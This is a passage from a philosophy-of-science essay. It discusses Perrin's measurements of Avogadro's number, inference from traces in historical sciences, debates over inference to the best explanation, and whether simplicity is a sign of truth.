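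In his most careful series he counted 13,000 grains at four levels, each 0.03 millimetres above the last. Their concentrations were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. If the concentration falls by the same fraction at each step, as it does in a gas, the figures should be close to 100, 48, 23 and 11.1. Perrin could then calculate N from the formula

N = RT ln(n₀/n) / [(4/3)πa³(Δ − δ)gh]

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, and n₀ and n the concentrations at two levels a height h apart. The denominator is the work needed to lift one grain from the lower level to the upper. In it, a is the grain's radius, Δ − δ is how much denser the grain is than water, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The radius was 0.000212 millimetres, the difference in density 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre, and the temperature 20 degrees. Using the figures for the bottom and top levels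 gives about 7.1 × 10²³. Perrin's own result from this series was 7.05 × 10²³.

The formula assumes that a visible grain has the same average energy of motion as a single molecule. Perrin conceded that nobody could assert this "without hesitation". Coko argues in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that no single experiment could have established both the value of N and the soundness of the method, because so many doubtful assumptions were involved. The agreement with other methods had to support both. The values of N available at the end of 1908 were as follows.

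| Phenomenon | Value of N (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | about 7 |
| Electric charge of ions (Cavendish Laboratory) | 4.3 to 9.6 |
| Radiation from hot bodies (Planck) | 6.1 |
| Radiation from hot bodies (Lorentz) | 7.7 |
| Radioactivity (Rutherford) | 6.2 to 7.7 |
| Height distribution of grains (Perrin) | 7.05 |

A slightly later calculation estimated the number of atoms in a gram-molecule of gas without relying on how grains behave in water. Radium emits particles that turn into ordinary helium atoms, and Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger found a way to count these particles one at a time. A gram of pure radium emits about 34 billion a second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year, and produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium gas in that year. A gram-molecule of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so it must contain about 6.2 × 10²³ atoms.

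In 1905 Albert Einstein derived a formula for how far a grain should drift. The average squared displacement along one direction in a time t is RTt/(3πηaN), where η is the viscosity of the liquid. Three experimenters, The Svedberg, Max Seddig and Victor Henri, tried and failed to verify it. Coko recounts that Perrin at first doubted the formula, because he was already convinced that molecules caused the motion. Then he and his students tested it with grains whose radius they knew exactly, and about 3,000 measurements of displacement gave 7.05 × 10²³ again. Softbites' *Putting the controversy over atomic-molecular theory to rest* describes how Newburgh, Peidle and Rueckner later repeated Perrin's experiments at Harvard and showed how impressive his measurement had been for its time.

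By 1913 Perrin could list thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, based on phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and the heat of radium. All of them lay between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. Scientific American gives a modern value of 6.022 × 10²³. All but two of Perrin's values are higher than that, so their errors may not have been fully independent. But their average is only about 10 percent too high, which matters little when the question is whether molecules exist.

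Ostwald came to accept atoms around 1909. In a statement that Lex Books reproduces, he credited J. J. Thomson's counting of gas ions and the work on Brownian motion, especially Perrin's, with "the experimental proof of the atomic nature of matter". Henri Poincaré, who had regarded atoms as a convenient hypothesis, said in 1912 that the chemist's atom had become a reality. Einstein later counted Mach among the converts, but Mach's late writings show little sign of this.

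### What the agreement proved

Philosophers agree that Perrin's work was a triumph but disagree about what it proved. Salmon saw it as a common-cause argument. If molecules did not exist, he reasoned, it would be an astonishing coincidence for such different experiments to give the same number. This stretches Reichenbach's principle, because no single earlier event produced the results from both a tube of radium in one laboratory and a drop of gamboge in another. The common factor is that both samples consist of molecules.

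Robert Hudson doubts that the number of methods mattered much. He thinks Perrin had one very reliable method, the height distribution, and used it to check the others. But checking results against a trusted value can itself produce agreement if experimenters adjust their work until it matches. Coko replies that most of the determinations were made at about the same time by people who did not know each other's results, and that Perrin remarked on how lucky this was.

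Stathis Psillos and Peter Achinstein both read the argument in terms of probability. For Psillos, the agreement is very likely if molecules exist and very unlikely if they do not, so it makes their existence highly probable unless the prior probability was tiny. Suppose that, without molecules, each method would be equally likely to give a number in any of ten powers of ten. The chance that four more methods would give a number in the same power of ten as the first is 1 in 10,000. If the agreement is nearly certain given molecules, it raises a prior of 0.1 to more than 0.999. Van Fraassen notes that Achinstein's version requires a prior of at least one half, which Achinstein can defend with evidence like Gouy's. Achinstein's *Is There a Valid Experimental Argument for Scientific Realism?* sets out an argument that starts from a list of the possible causes of Brownian motion and eliminates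 all but the motion of molecules.

Norton objects to assumptions like an even spread over ten powers of ten, but the argument works without the exact figure, as long as the methods would probably have disagreed if matter were continuous. Nobody had a theory of continuous matter that predicted they would agree.

Van Fraassen thinks that all these readings mistake what Perrin was doing. He holds that scientists must be able to measure the quantities in a good physical theory, with the help of the theory itself, and that different measurements must give the same value. For a century the kinetic theory had not met this demand, and Perrin's experiments showed that it could. On this view, Perrin tied a theoretical quantity to measurement, so physicists could stop looking for an alternative to atomic models, but whether molecules exist was a separate question. Van Fraassen adds that Perrin treated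 molecules as hard elastic spheres, which they are not.

Perrin himself showed how to state his results without mentioning molecules. If one equation gives N in terms of Brownian motion and another gives it in terms of radiation, we can set the two equal and N drops out. The result is a law connecting the radiation from a furnace with the spread of tiny spheres in water. A constructive empiricist can accept that law without seeking an explanation for it, while a realist will want to know why furnaces and emulsions should be connected at all, and so appeals to abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The point about hard spheres does show that the evidence did not establish every detail of Perrin's theory, but it is less damaging to the claim that matter comes in separate units, about 6 × 10²³ to the gram-molecule, because the count of helium atoms does not depend on their shape.

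George Smith and Raghav Seth re-examined Perrin's Brownian experiments in a 2020 book. They regard his measurements as exemplary cases of using theory to obtain a value for something inaccessible, but they take seriously the doubt about whether he measured a property of the molecules themselves. Perrin measured the energy of the grains, and he needed a further assumption to equate it with the energy of molecules. In their chapter *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory*, Smith and Seth consider what follows without that assumption. They conclude that the results are some evidence for the kinetic theory, though less than people usually claim, and conclusive evidence for the more modest claim that the liquid undergoes constant, highly localized random fluctuations, which could not happen in a continuous fluid. This seems a fair estimate of the Brownian experiments taken alone. The overall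 case for molecules was stronger because it also included the evidence from radioactivity, radiation and electric charge.

### Traces of the deep past

Physicists can repeat Perrin's experiment, but nobody can rerun an extinction or the history of a language. Researchers who study the past depend on traces, which they often interpret by inferring a common cause. Many English words that begin with *f* have Spanish counterparts that begin with *p*, such as *father* and *padre*, or *fish* and *pez*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this pattern to a consonant in Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of both languages. Regular pairings are evidence of common descent even when the sounds are not similar. For example, Latin *du-* regularly corresponds to Armenian *erk-*, as in *duo* and *erku*, the words for "two".

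The philosopher Carol Cleland has argued since 2001 that such inferences can be as secure as those of experimental science. Her argument draws on an asymmetry that David Lewis described. An event usually leaves many more traces than anyone would need to infer that it happened. A burglar who breaks a window scatters glass, leaves footprints and disturbs the dust. A detective needs only some of these traces to infer the break-in, but the burglar would find it very hard to remove them all. Cleland recommends that scientists formulate several rival hypotheses and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that clearly favours one of them.

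Her main example is the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez, with Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, reported that a thin layer of clay from that time contained far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the earth's crust and more common in meteorites, but volcanoes were a serious rival explanation because they can bring it up from deep in the earth. Geologists then found quartz grains in the same layer with a pattern of fractures that forms under the extreme pressure of an impact, and in 1991 a team identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico, about 180 kilometres across. An impact would be expected to leave all three traces, while without an impact each would need its own explanation. These traces are much better evidence that an asteroid struck than that it killed the dinosaurs. To show that it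 killed them, palaeontologists also have to show that species died out at the right moment and consider the huge volcanic eruptions in India at around the same time.

Derek Turner replied in *Making Prehistory* (2007) that the asteroid is a favourable case. An event may leave many traces, but they are no help once they have decayed, and theories of how fossils form often explain why most of the evidence is gone. Physicists can use their theories to design experiments that create new evidence, but palaeontologists depend on finding fossils that have survived. When different pasts would have left the same remains, researchers may never be able to tell which one happened.

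Turner gave dinosaur colours as an example of something we would never know. In 2010 two teams reported tiny pigment-bearing structures in fossil feathers, and by comparing their shapes with those in living birds they inferred that one small dinosaur had a reddish-brown striped tail. The discovery shows that it is risky to declare a trace lost, because what counts as a trace depends partly on what scientists have learned to interpret. It does not refute Turner's general argument, since the structures had to survive for anyone to find them.

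Adrian Currie, in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), argues that both sides concentrate too much on traces. Historical scientists also use living animals, experiments and computer models, and combine whatever evidence they can get. One of his cases is the marsupial lion, an extinct Australian predator. Researchers have investigated how it hunted by comparing its teeth and limbs with those of living animals and modelling the forces its skull could withstand. None of these results would be convincing alone. But three independent results that each favour a hypothesis by 3 to 1 together favour it by 27 to 1.

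Independence matters as much here as it did for the two essays. If all three sources rely on the assumption that the marsupial lion's muscles worked like a cat's, an error in that assumption could bias all three in the same way, and their combined support might be little better than 3 to 1.

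## Explanatory success as evidence

Traces that agree support a hypothesis because they would be unlikely to agree if the hypothesis were false. Many scientists and philosophers, including Darwin, go further and hold that a hypothesis also gains support from explaining the facts well. For example, upland geese have webbed feet but rarely go near water. Natural selection explains this, since the geese may descend from birds that swam, and it explains a great many other facts about living things. Critics had called arguing from explanatory success unsafe. Darwin replied in the last edition of *On the Origin of Species* that a false theory could hardly explain so much so satisfactorily.

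### Suspecting, inferring and comparing

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction" for a more modest kind of inference than it means today. He set out the pattern in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, from a 1903 lecture. Someone observes a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true.

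Peirce thought that scientists form new hypotheses in this way and test them afterwards. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the pattern cannot produce a new idea, because the hypothesis already appears in one of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* considers another reading, on which the pattern picks out hypotheses that deserve testing. Abduction would then give us a reason to pursue a hypothesis, not to believe it. Frankfurt rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact. But far fewer would explain the fact satisfactorily, and that may be what Peirce meant by a hypothesis making a fact "a matter of course".

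In the modern sense, abduction is a way of justifying a hypothesis that someone has already thought of. Gilbert Harman named it "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out several versions, all of which start from some evidence and a list of candidate explanations. In the simple version, one infers that the best explanation on the list is true. This is a large step, because the premise only compares the hypothesis with its listed rivals. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton therefore required the best explanation to be good enough as well. Theo Kuipers instead allowed only the conclusion that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others on the list.

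All of these rules need an account of what makes one explanation better than another. Philosophers usually appeal to theoretical virtues, features other than fit with the data, such as simplicity, scope and coherence with other theories. Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. Advising people to infer the likeliest explanation is uninformative, because it amounts to telling them to believe whatever is most probable. The substantial claim is that the loveliest explanation also tends to be the likeliest.

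### Neptune and Vulcan

The inferences to Neptune and Vulcan were both abductions. Uranus did not follow its predicted orbit. Newton's theory had succeeded so often that an eighth planet seemed a much better explanation than an error in the theory. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated where this planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune near the predicted place.

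Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly rotates, so its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, moves around the sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for nearly all of this motion, but Le Verrier found that it left roughly 40 seconds of arc (40/3600 of a degree) per century unexplained. An undiscovered planet inside Mercury's orbit, which came to be called Vulcan, could have supplied the missing pull. Vulcan was a good explanation by most standards, because it was a familiar kind of cause, it left Newton's theory intact, and the same reasoning had recently led to the discovery of Neptune. But by 1895 the astronomer Simon Newcomb thought that a planet of sufficient mass could not have escaped notice for so long.

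Norton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2021) describes why the other explanations of Mercury's motion failed. If the sun were flattened at the poles, its gravity would turn Mercury's orbit, but the flattening would have to be much greater than observations allowed. Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r², with δ = 0.0000001574. Under that law, an orbit turns by about 180° × δ, or a tenth of a second of arc, in each revolution. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions per century, which gives 42 seconds. But the moon makes about 1,337, so its orbit would turn by an extra two minutes of arc per century, which conflicted with its observed motion. Hugo von Seeliger proposed that the motion came from a cloud of matter around the sun, visible as a faint glow called the zodiacal light. In 1915 Erwin Freundlich calculated that the cloud was not nearly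 dense enough. That November, Einstein showed that general relativity implied the missing motion without any quantity he could have adjusted to fit it.

Before the searches began, the argument for Vulcan looked about as good as the argument for Neptune. But astronomers had thought of the true explanation for Uranus's orbit, while explaining Mercury's required a theory of gravity that nobody would conceive for another half-century. They discovered their mistake because they could look for the planet. If Vulcan had been impossible to observe, they would have learned of the mistake only when someone developed a better theory. Einstein was more cautious than the simple rule allows, and called the Mercury result "an important confirmation" of his theory rather than a proof.

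### Thomson and the cathode rays

The case for electrons, which cannot be found with a telescope, is a better guide to reasoning about hidden things. If a physicist pumps most of the air out of a glass tube and puts a high voltage across it, rays stream from the negative terminal, or cathode. In the 1890s most German physicists thought these cathode rays were waves in the ether, while J. J. Thomson, in England, thought they were negatively charged particles.

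Both sides relied on abduction. In 1894 Philipp Lenard showed that the rays could cross a space containing so little gas that no known process in matter, such as sound, could continue there. He reasoned that the rays had to be a process in either matter or the ether, and since almost no matter was left, they were a process in the ether. He already knew that a magnet bends the rays as it would bend a stream of negative particles, but he dismissed this resemblance as superficial. He thought that if the rays were moving matter, the amount of bending would depend on the gas and its pressure, and it depended on neither.

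Thomson reported in 1897 that the rays gave a negative charge to a metal vessel that caught them, and that electric fields deflected them as well as magnetic ones. The principle behind his main measurement is simple. A magnetic field of strength B pushes a particle with charge e and speed v sideways with a force evB. If the particle's mass is m, it moves in a circle of radius r = mv/(eB). An electric field of strength E pushes it with a force eE, so if the two forces balance, v must equal E/B. Putting this speed into the formula for the radius gives

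m/e = rB²/E

and a physicist can measure everything on the right. Thomson got the same ratio of mass to charge whatever the cathode was made of. He could see "no escape from the conclusion" that the rays were charged particles of matter.

Thomson also argued against the view that cathode rays were waves, because a wave bends only if it travels faster in some places than in others. Light bends above hot sand and produces a mirage, for instance, because it travels faster in the thin, hot air near the ground. A uniform magnetic field is the same everywhere, so it should not bend a wave, but it made the cathode rays travel in a circle.

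Then in 1927 Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer scattered electrons off a nickel crystal and found the kind of pattern waves produce. In quantum mechanics, a uniform magnetic field can bend an electron wave without making it travel faster in one place than in another. Norton says that Thomson's inference therefore reached the wrong conclusion. This is a little harsh. The assumption that anything that behaves so much like a particle cannot also be a wave was wrong, but the negative charge and the fixed ratio of mass to charge are both still accepted.

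Norton concludes from such cases that explanation itself contributes very little to inference to the best explanation. Scientists first show that a rival is worse than the hypothesis they favour, either because the evidence contradicts the rival or because the rival needs further assumptions for which there is no evidence, a burden Norton calls "evidential debt". Then they assume, often without saying so, that no other hypothesis would do better. The favoured hypothesis has to fit the evidence, but it does not need special explanatory merit. If Seeliger's cloud had been dense enough, it would have been a good explanation of Mercury's motion, however elegant Einstein's theory was.

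This describes the disputes over Mercury and the cathode rays well. It is less helpful with empirically equivalent rivals, because no evidence can contradict one of them without contradicting the other. The choice then depends entirely on which theory makes unnecessary assumptions, and people disagree about whether that is a reason to think it false.

### The best of a bad lot

In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". To infer that it is true, we need some reason to think that the true explanation is among those we have considered, and he saw no reason to suppose that people are so good at coming up with hypotheses.

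Adding "none of the above" to the list makes it complete by definition, but "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains anything. Suppose hypothesis A has a prior probability of 0.4, its rival B has 0.2, and "none of the above" has 0.4. The evidence has a likelihood of 0.5 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. Its likelihood if neither is true depends on theories that nobody has formulated. The probability of A given the evidence is then as follows.

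| Likelihood of the evidence under "none of the above" | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.32 |

Adding the extra entry makes the list complete, but it leaves open whether A is probably true or probably false. The odds of A against B, however, are 10 to 1 in every row. Kuipers's rule is therefore the least vulnerable to the objection, since it only compares hypotheses on the list. But its conclusion may be of little use, because a theory can be closer to the truth than its rivals and still be far from it. Requiring a good enough explanation helps less, because nobody has given a precise standard and the Vulcan hypothesis would probably have met any reasonable one.

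Psillos and Lipton reply that scientists draw up their lists using background knowledge, which rules out most hypotheses before anyone compares explanations. Cabrera, in an overview also called *Inference to the Best Explanation*, defends this reply but gives an example that is awkward for it. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets, now called photons, to explain how it knocks electrons out of metal. Most physicists rejected the idea for nearly twenty years because they took it as established that light is a wave, so their background knowledge led them to rule out a correct hypothesis.

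Cabrera answers that no inductive method is infallible, and that anyone who distrusts all background knowledge must give up on scientific inference altogether. That is true, but one can distrust some background knowledge without distrusting all of it. Doctors diagnosing a common illness have good reason to think the correct diagnosis is among those they are considering, since they have seen thousands of cases and learned how most of them turned out. Physicists who explain a phenomenon by some new kind of entity have much less reason to think they have considered the correct explanation, though a long and unsuccessful search for rival explanations might give them some.

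### Informative theories and losing bets

Van Fraassen's other two objections concern probability. He argued that a better explanation has to be more informative, and that a more informative theory cannot be more likely to be true. For example, "there is a planet beyond Uranus" is more probable than "there is a planet beyond Uranus with seventeen times Earth's mass", although the second claim explains more about Uranus's orbit.

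The rule that a longer claim cannot be more probable than a shorter one holds only when the longer claim contains the shorter, and rival explanations normally do not contain each other. Special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, for example, make the same predictions, but neither is an extension of the other. The rule does apply to the claims that a theory is true and that it is empirically adequate, because the first contains the second. But a realist only has to say that the theory's truth is probable enough to believe, even if its empirical adequacy is more probable. If the probability of empirical adequacy is 0.95, the probability of truth could still be 0.9.

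The remaining objection is to giving a hypothesis extra probability, beyond what Bayes' theorem allows, because it explains the evidence well. Van Fraassen used an argument by David Lewis to show that anyone who does this will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose an urn contains either 80 percent violet balls or 20 percent, with equal probability, and someone is about to draw one ball. If it is violet, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.8 that the urn is mostly violet. Ann plans to raise this to 0.9, because a mostly violet urn is the best explanation of a violet ball. A bookmaker who knows her plan offers her these bets:

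- Before the draw, Ann sells the bookmaker a ticket for $80. She must pay $100 if the urn is mostly violet, but they cancel the sale if the ball is green.
- Also before the draw, she bets $5 at even odds that the ball will be violet.
- If the ball is violet, she buys a ticket like the one she sold, for $90.

Each bet is fair by Ann's own probabilities when she makes it, but together they leave her $5 poorer whether the ball is violet or green. If it is violet, the two tickets cancel out except for a $10 loss, and she wins $5 on the side bet. If it is green, she loses only the $5 side bet.

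Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a disadvantage in one respect may be worth accepting for an advantage in another. Igor Douven has run simulations in which people who give a bonus to hypotheses that explain the evidence well often reach a high probability for the true hypothesis sooner. Douven also argues that coherence belongs to a whole package of rules, including rules about which bets to accept, so we cannot call a rule for changing probabilities incoherent without considering the rest of the package.

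These replies weaken the argument from sure loss, but a broader argument for Bayes' theorem does not rely on a bookmaker. In 1976 Brown proved that no other way of revising probabilities can be expected to lead to better decisions, judged by the probabilities people hold before the evidence arrives. Ann might do better with another method by luck, or because her original probabilities were wrong, but she cannot expect to do better while she trusts those probabilities. So it seems best not to add a separate bonus for explanation to the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives. Defenders of abduction can accept this if explanation affects the probabilities in some other way.

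### Whether explanation adds anything to the evidence

Sober, whose example of the copied essays showed how coincidences support common causes, denies that it does. In 2013 Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, considered a hypothesis H, an observation O, and the further claim E that H would explain O if both were true. They argued that once we know O, learning E should not change the probability of H:

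P(H | O and E) = P(H | O)

Roche and Sober ask us to suppose that in a large random sample of people over 50, 30 percent smoked heavily before that age, but 70 percent of those who later got lung cancer did. Joe, who is over 50 and was not in the sample, gets lung cancer. The probability that he was a heavy smoker before 50 is then about 0.7. Next we learn that if he did smoke heavily, his smoking would explain the cancer. They argue that the probability should stay at 0.7, because the sample data already determine it. The probability would be the same if the statistician R. A. Fisher had been right that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, in which case smoking would not explain Joe's cancer.

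Kevin McCain and Ted Poston objected that not all evidence consists of frequencies. They argued that Newton's theory gained support from its ability to explain the planets' orbits. Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, replied that observing the orbits raises the theory's probability because the theory logically implies them, and that learning that the theory also explains them does not raise it further.

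McCain and Poston also argued that explanation makes a probability more stable. They imagined an urn that would explode if it held unequal numbers of blue and red spheres. Two people give the next sphere an even chance of being blue, but only Sally knows about the explosions. If the next ten spheres are all blue, the other person will change the estimate, but Sally will not. Roche and Sober replied that her estimate is stable because she knows that unequal numbers cause an explosion, and that having an explanation adds nothing to this stability.

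A stronger reply is that frequencies are evidence about Joe only if something explains them. Climenhaga (2016), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, points out that if the link between smoking and cancer were a fluke, we should not expect it to continue, so Joe's cancer would not be evidence about whether he smoked. The probability that he smoked would go back to 0.3. If we are 99 percent sure the connection is real, that probability is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.696. Learning that smoking causes cancer raises it to 0.7. If a small sample had left us only 50 percent sure, the probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

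Roche and Sober, in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation*, rightly describe this case as slightly different from their own, since Climenhaga's claim is about smoking and cancer in general, while theirs is about what would explain Joe's illness. The calculation also shows why both sides can seem right. With plenty of data, the explanatory claim makes almost no difference, and what difference it makes comes from ruling out a fluke, which Fisher's gene would have done just as well.

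Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, grants that learning E makes no difference in the original case, but finds a hidden explanatory assumption in it. The sample is a guide to Joe only if the causes that determine whether its members smoke also act on him. If Joe were an extraterrestrial in a distant galaxy, the 70 percent would be irrelevant. Lange concludes that explanation can matter in its own right even though it works through background beliefs. His argument shows that people cannot decide which data bear on a question without some idea of what might explain what, though it does not restore the bonus that van Fraassen attacked.

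Lipton proposed a way to use such ideas within Bayes' theorem. The theorem does not supply the priors and likelihoods, and people often estimate them by thinking about explanations. The geologist who gave clay a probability of 0.9 if the valley had held a lake presumably considered how lakes deposit clay. Dellsén and Trpin write in *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence* that some philosophers regard abduction as a basic form of inference, some as a shortcut for people who cannot carry out the full Bayesian calculation, and some as a preference for explanatory hypotheses within that calculation.

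Lipton's proposal is convincing as an account of how people arrive at likelihoods, but it is harder to apply to priors. Roche and Sober observe that most priors come from earlier evidence, so their argument applies to those priors too. Before there is any evidence, it is unclear what there is to explain. If you do not know whether Joe has cancer, you cannot tell whether the hypothesis that he smoked explains a lot or very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty. Someone who sees no link between explanation and truth may already, for no particular reason, give the best explanation a higher prior than Lipton's followers do, and it is unclear what that person would have to change to follow the proposal.

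Explanatory success is hardest to use as evidence when theories are empirically equivalent. Their likelihoods are the same, so explanation can favour one of them only through the priors. Most arguments that special relativity explains more than Lorentz's theory rely on the fact that it does without an ether. They are therefore appeals to parsimony, and are no stronger than the case for thinking that parsimonious theories are more likely to be true.

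### Whether the rule is reliable

In the 1980s Richard Boyd tried to defend abduction by pointing to the success of science. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments, for example to decide which disturbances to guard against. These methods keep producing theories that predict observations accurately. Boyd argued that the best explanation of this success is that the theories behind the methods are at least approximately true. Since scientists reached most of those theories by abduction, he concluded that abduction must be reliable.

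Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that the argument is circular, because it is itself an inference to the best explanation. Psillos replied in 1999 with a distinction he credited to Richard Braithwaite. An argument is premise-circular, and therefore worthless, if its conclusion is one of its premises. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule to reach a conclusion about that rule. Psillos thought rule-circularity could be acceptable as long as using the rule did not guarantee a favourable conclusion about it. Boyd's argument meets that condition, because someone reasoning by abduction could have found that the success of science is best explained by something other than the truth of its theories.

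But the condition is too easy to meet. A community that always inferred the worst explanation could meet it. Its theories would constantly fail, and the worst explanation of these failures is that its rule is reliable, so by its own rule it would conclude that the rule is reliable. Psillos excludes such cases by also requiring that there be no reason to doubt the rule. We have plenty of reason to doubt the community's rule, but we also have some reason to doubt abduction, since it led astronomers to infer the nonexistent planet Vulcan, and Psillos does not say how many errors would count as a reason to doubt a rule. He accepts that Boyd's argument may not convert a sceptic but thinks it can still reassure people who already trust abduction. This is a modest result, because sceptics are the people who need an argument.

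Other philosophers, including Rom Harré, Alexander Bird and Philip Kitcher, have suggested counting successes. Every time an abduction turns out to be right, as with Neptune, it adds some support to the claim that abduction is reliable, just as every black raven adds some support to the claim that all ravens are black. This argument does not use abduction, so it is not circular in the way Boyd's is, but the count must include failures. The clearest successes are those that someone later checked by observation, so they are better evidence that abduction is reliable for hidden planets than for entities that nobody could ever observe.

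## Simplicity as a sign of truth

If special relativity explains more than Lorentz's theory only because it does without an ether, the argument for it depends on whether simpler theories are more likely to be true. Many scientists have assumed that they are. Newton told his readers to admit no more causes than are needed to explain what we see, because nature "affects not the pomp of superfluous causes". This advice is usually called Occam's razor, after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, although the modern versions have little to do with him.

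### Simple worlds and simple theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony, which is simplicity in what a theory says exists, from elegance, which depends on how few and how concise the theory's principles are. The two often conflict. Astronomers made their theory of the solar system less parsimonious by adding Neptune, but they could keep Newton's laws unchanged. Copernicus and Kepler made astronomy more elegant because they needed fewer circles upon circles and fewer free parameters (quantities a theory leaves open and fits to the data), but neither removed a planet.

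The philosopher David Lewis made a much more extreme trade. He held that other possible worlds are as real as ours because this let him manage with fewer basic ideas, and he thought this simplification justified accepting the extra worlds. Brenner, in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, asks how anyone could tell whether it does.

Parsimony also depends on what one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* give the example of a damaged lawn. Blaming twelve rabbits involves one kind of animal, while blaming one deer and three rabbits involves two kinds but fewer animals. Most philosophers count kinds, and Lewis saw no merit in merely having fewer individuals.

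Physicists seem to prefer hypotheses with fewer unseen particles. In the 1930s they found that half a unit of spin went missing when certain atoms emitted an electron. They postulated one unseen particle with a spin of 1/2, the neutrino, although ten particles with a spin of 1/20 would have accounted for the loss equally well. But no experiment had found 1/20 of a unit missing, as expected if no particle has so little spin. The ten-particle hypothesis therefore needs an extra rule that the particles always appear in tens. Other experiments thus gave some support to the preference for one neutrino, and physicists did not need a general principle that small numbers are more likely.

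### Relativity and the ether

Lorentz and Poincaré held that light travels through an ether at absolute rest. In special relativity, light in a vacuum has the same speed for every observer, so the theory includes no ether. Both theories fit the experiments, but special relativity postulates one fewer thing, so philosophers and scientists often cite it as a victory for Occam's razor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that special relativity had advantages besides simplicity. Lorentz and Poincaré had patched their theory to match the observations, without any physical reason for the patches. Their theory also made length puzzling, because it implied that a rod moving through the ether at speed v shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At 60 percent of the speed of light, a metre rod would be 80 centimetres long. Only an observer at rest in the ether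 could measure lengths without correcting for this, yet the theory implied that nobody could find out who was at rest.

Special relativity therefore had other advantages besides parsimony, so we cannot tell from this episode how much parsimony would have counted alone. To find out, we would need a case in which the more parsimonious theory had no other advantage. The Encyclopedia's candidate is a dispute about whether animals and plants crossed the oceans or spread over land bridges that have since vanished. Even there, the two sides argued mainly about whether the known facts could be explained without the bridges, which is a question about evidence.

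Physicists who drop the ether may either stop postulating it or deny that it exists. Sober calls these the agnostic and atheistic versions of Occam's razor. Probability theory supports the agnostic version, because "quantum mechanics is true and there are unicorns" can't be more probable than "quantum mechanics is true". But "quantum mechanics is true and there are no unicorns" also adds a claim, so the same rule gives no reason to deny that unicorns exist.

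The chemist Antoine Lavoisier overlooked this difference when he attacked phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. He wrote that if chemistry could manage without phlogiston, it was "infinitely likely that the principle does not exist". To reach that conclusion, he needed either evidence against phlogiston or a reason to think it improbable from the start.

### Giving simpler hypotheses higher priors

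Richard Swinburne holds that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is the most likely to be true, and that we know this a priori (independently of experience). He regards the principle as ultimate, so he does not derive it from anything more basic. The Encyclopedia remarks that such a defence is hard to distinguish from no defence at all. Brenner knows of no good argument that simplicity is a sign of truth, but suspects that so many of our beliefs depend on the assumption that it is that we would have to become sceptics about almost everything if we gave it up.

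Brenner may be right that we need some preference for simplicity, since infinitely many curves fit any set of measurements and we have to choose one to predict the next. But we still have to decide whether to count principles, kinds or individuals, and how much weight to give the result. The preference also isn't universal. Lange's *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice* (2022) cites Wesley Salmon's observation that in anthropology and sociology a very simple hypothesis may be implausible because it is probably an oversimplification. Researchers in those fields have learned from experience that most events have many causes. Sober concludes that appeals to parsimony always depend on background assumptions about the subject, and that no single justification covers all such appeals.

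Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, argue that the usual defences of simplicity don't explain how preferring simpler theories helps find the truth, unless they assume the truth is simple. They prefer a defence based on how often scientists have to change their minds. Oliver Schulte worked out a version of it for particles. A physicist who assumes that a kind of particle does not exist until someone detects one will change position at most once. A colleague who assumes the particle exists until a million experiments have failed to detect it would have to change position twice if the two-millionth experiment detected it.

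This is a good reason to adopt the rule as a policy, but it does not make the particle any less probable. It also does not help with things that nobody could ever detect, because neither someone who always believes in an undetectable ether nor someone who never does will have to change position.

Harold Jeffreys, a pioneer of Bayesian statistics, tried to turn the preference for simplicity into numbers. In work that began with Dorothy Wrinch in 1921, he proposed that simpler laws have higher prior probabilities. He later suggested a prior of 2^(−k) for any law that scientists can write as a differential equation, where k is the sum of three numbers: the order of the equation (the highest derivative in it), its degree (the power to which that derivative is raised) and the absolute values of its coefficients. Applied to three simple kinds of curve, the rule gives these figures:

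| Curve | Equation | k | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line | dy/dx = 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1/8 |
| Straight line | d²y/dx² = 0 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1/16 |
| Parabola | d³y/dx³ = 0 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 1/32 |

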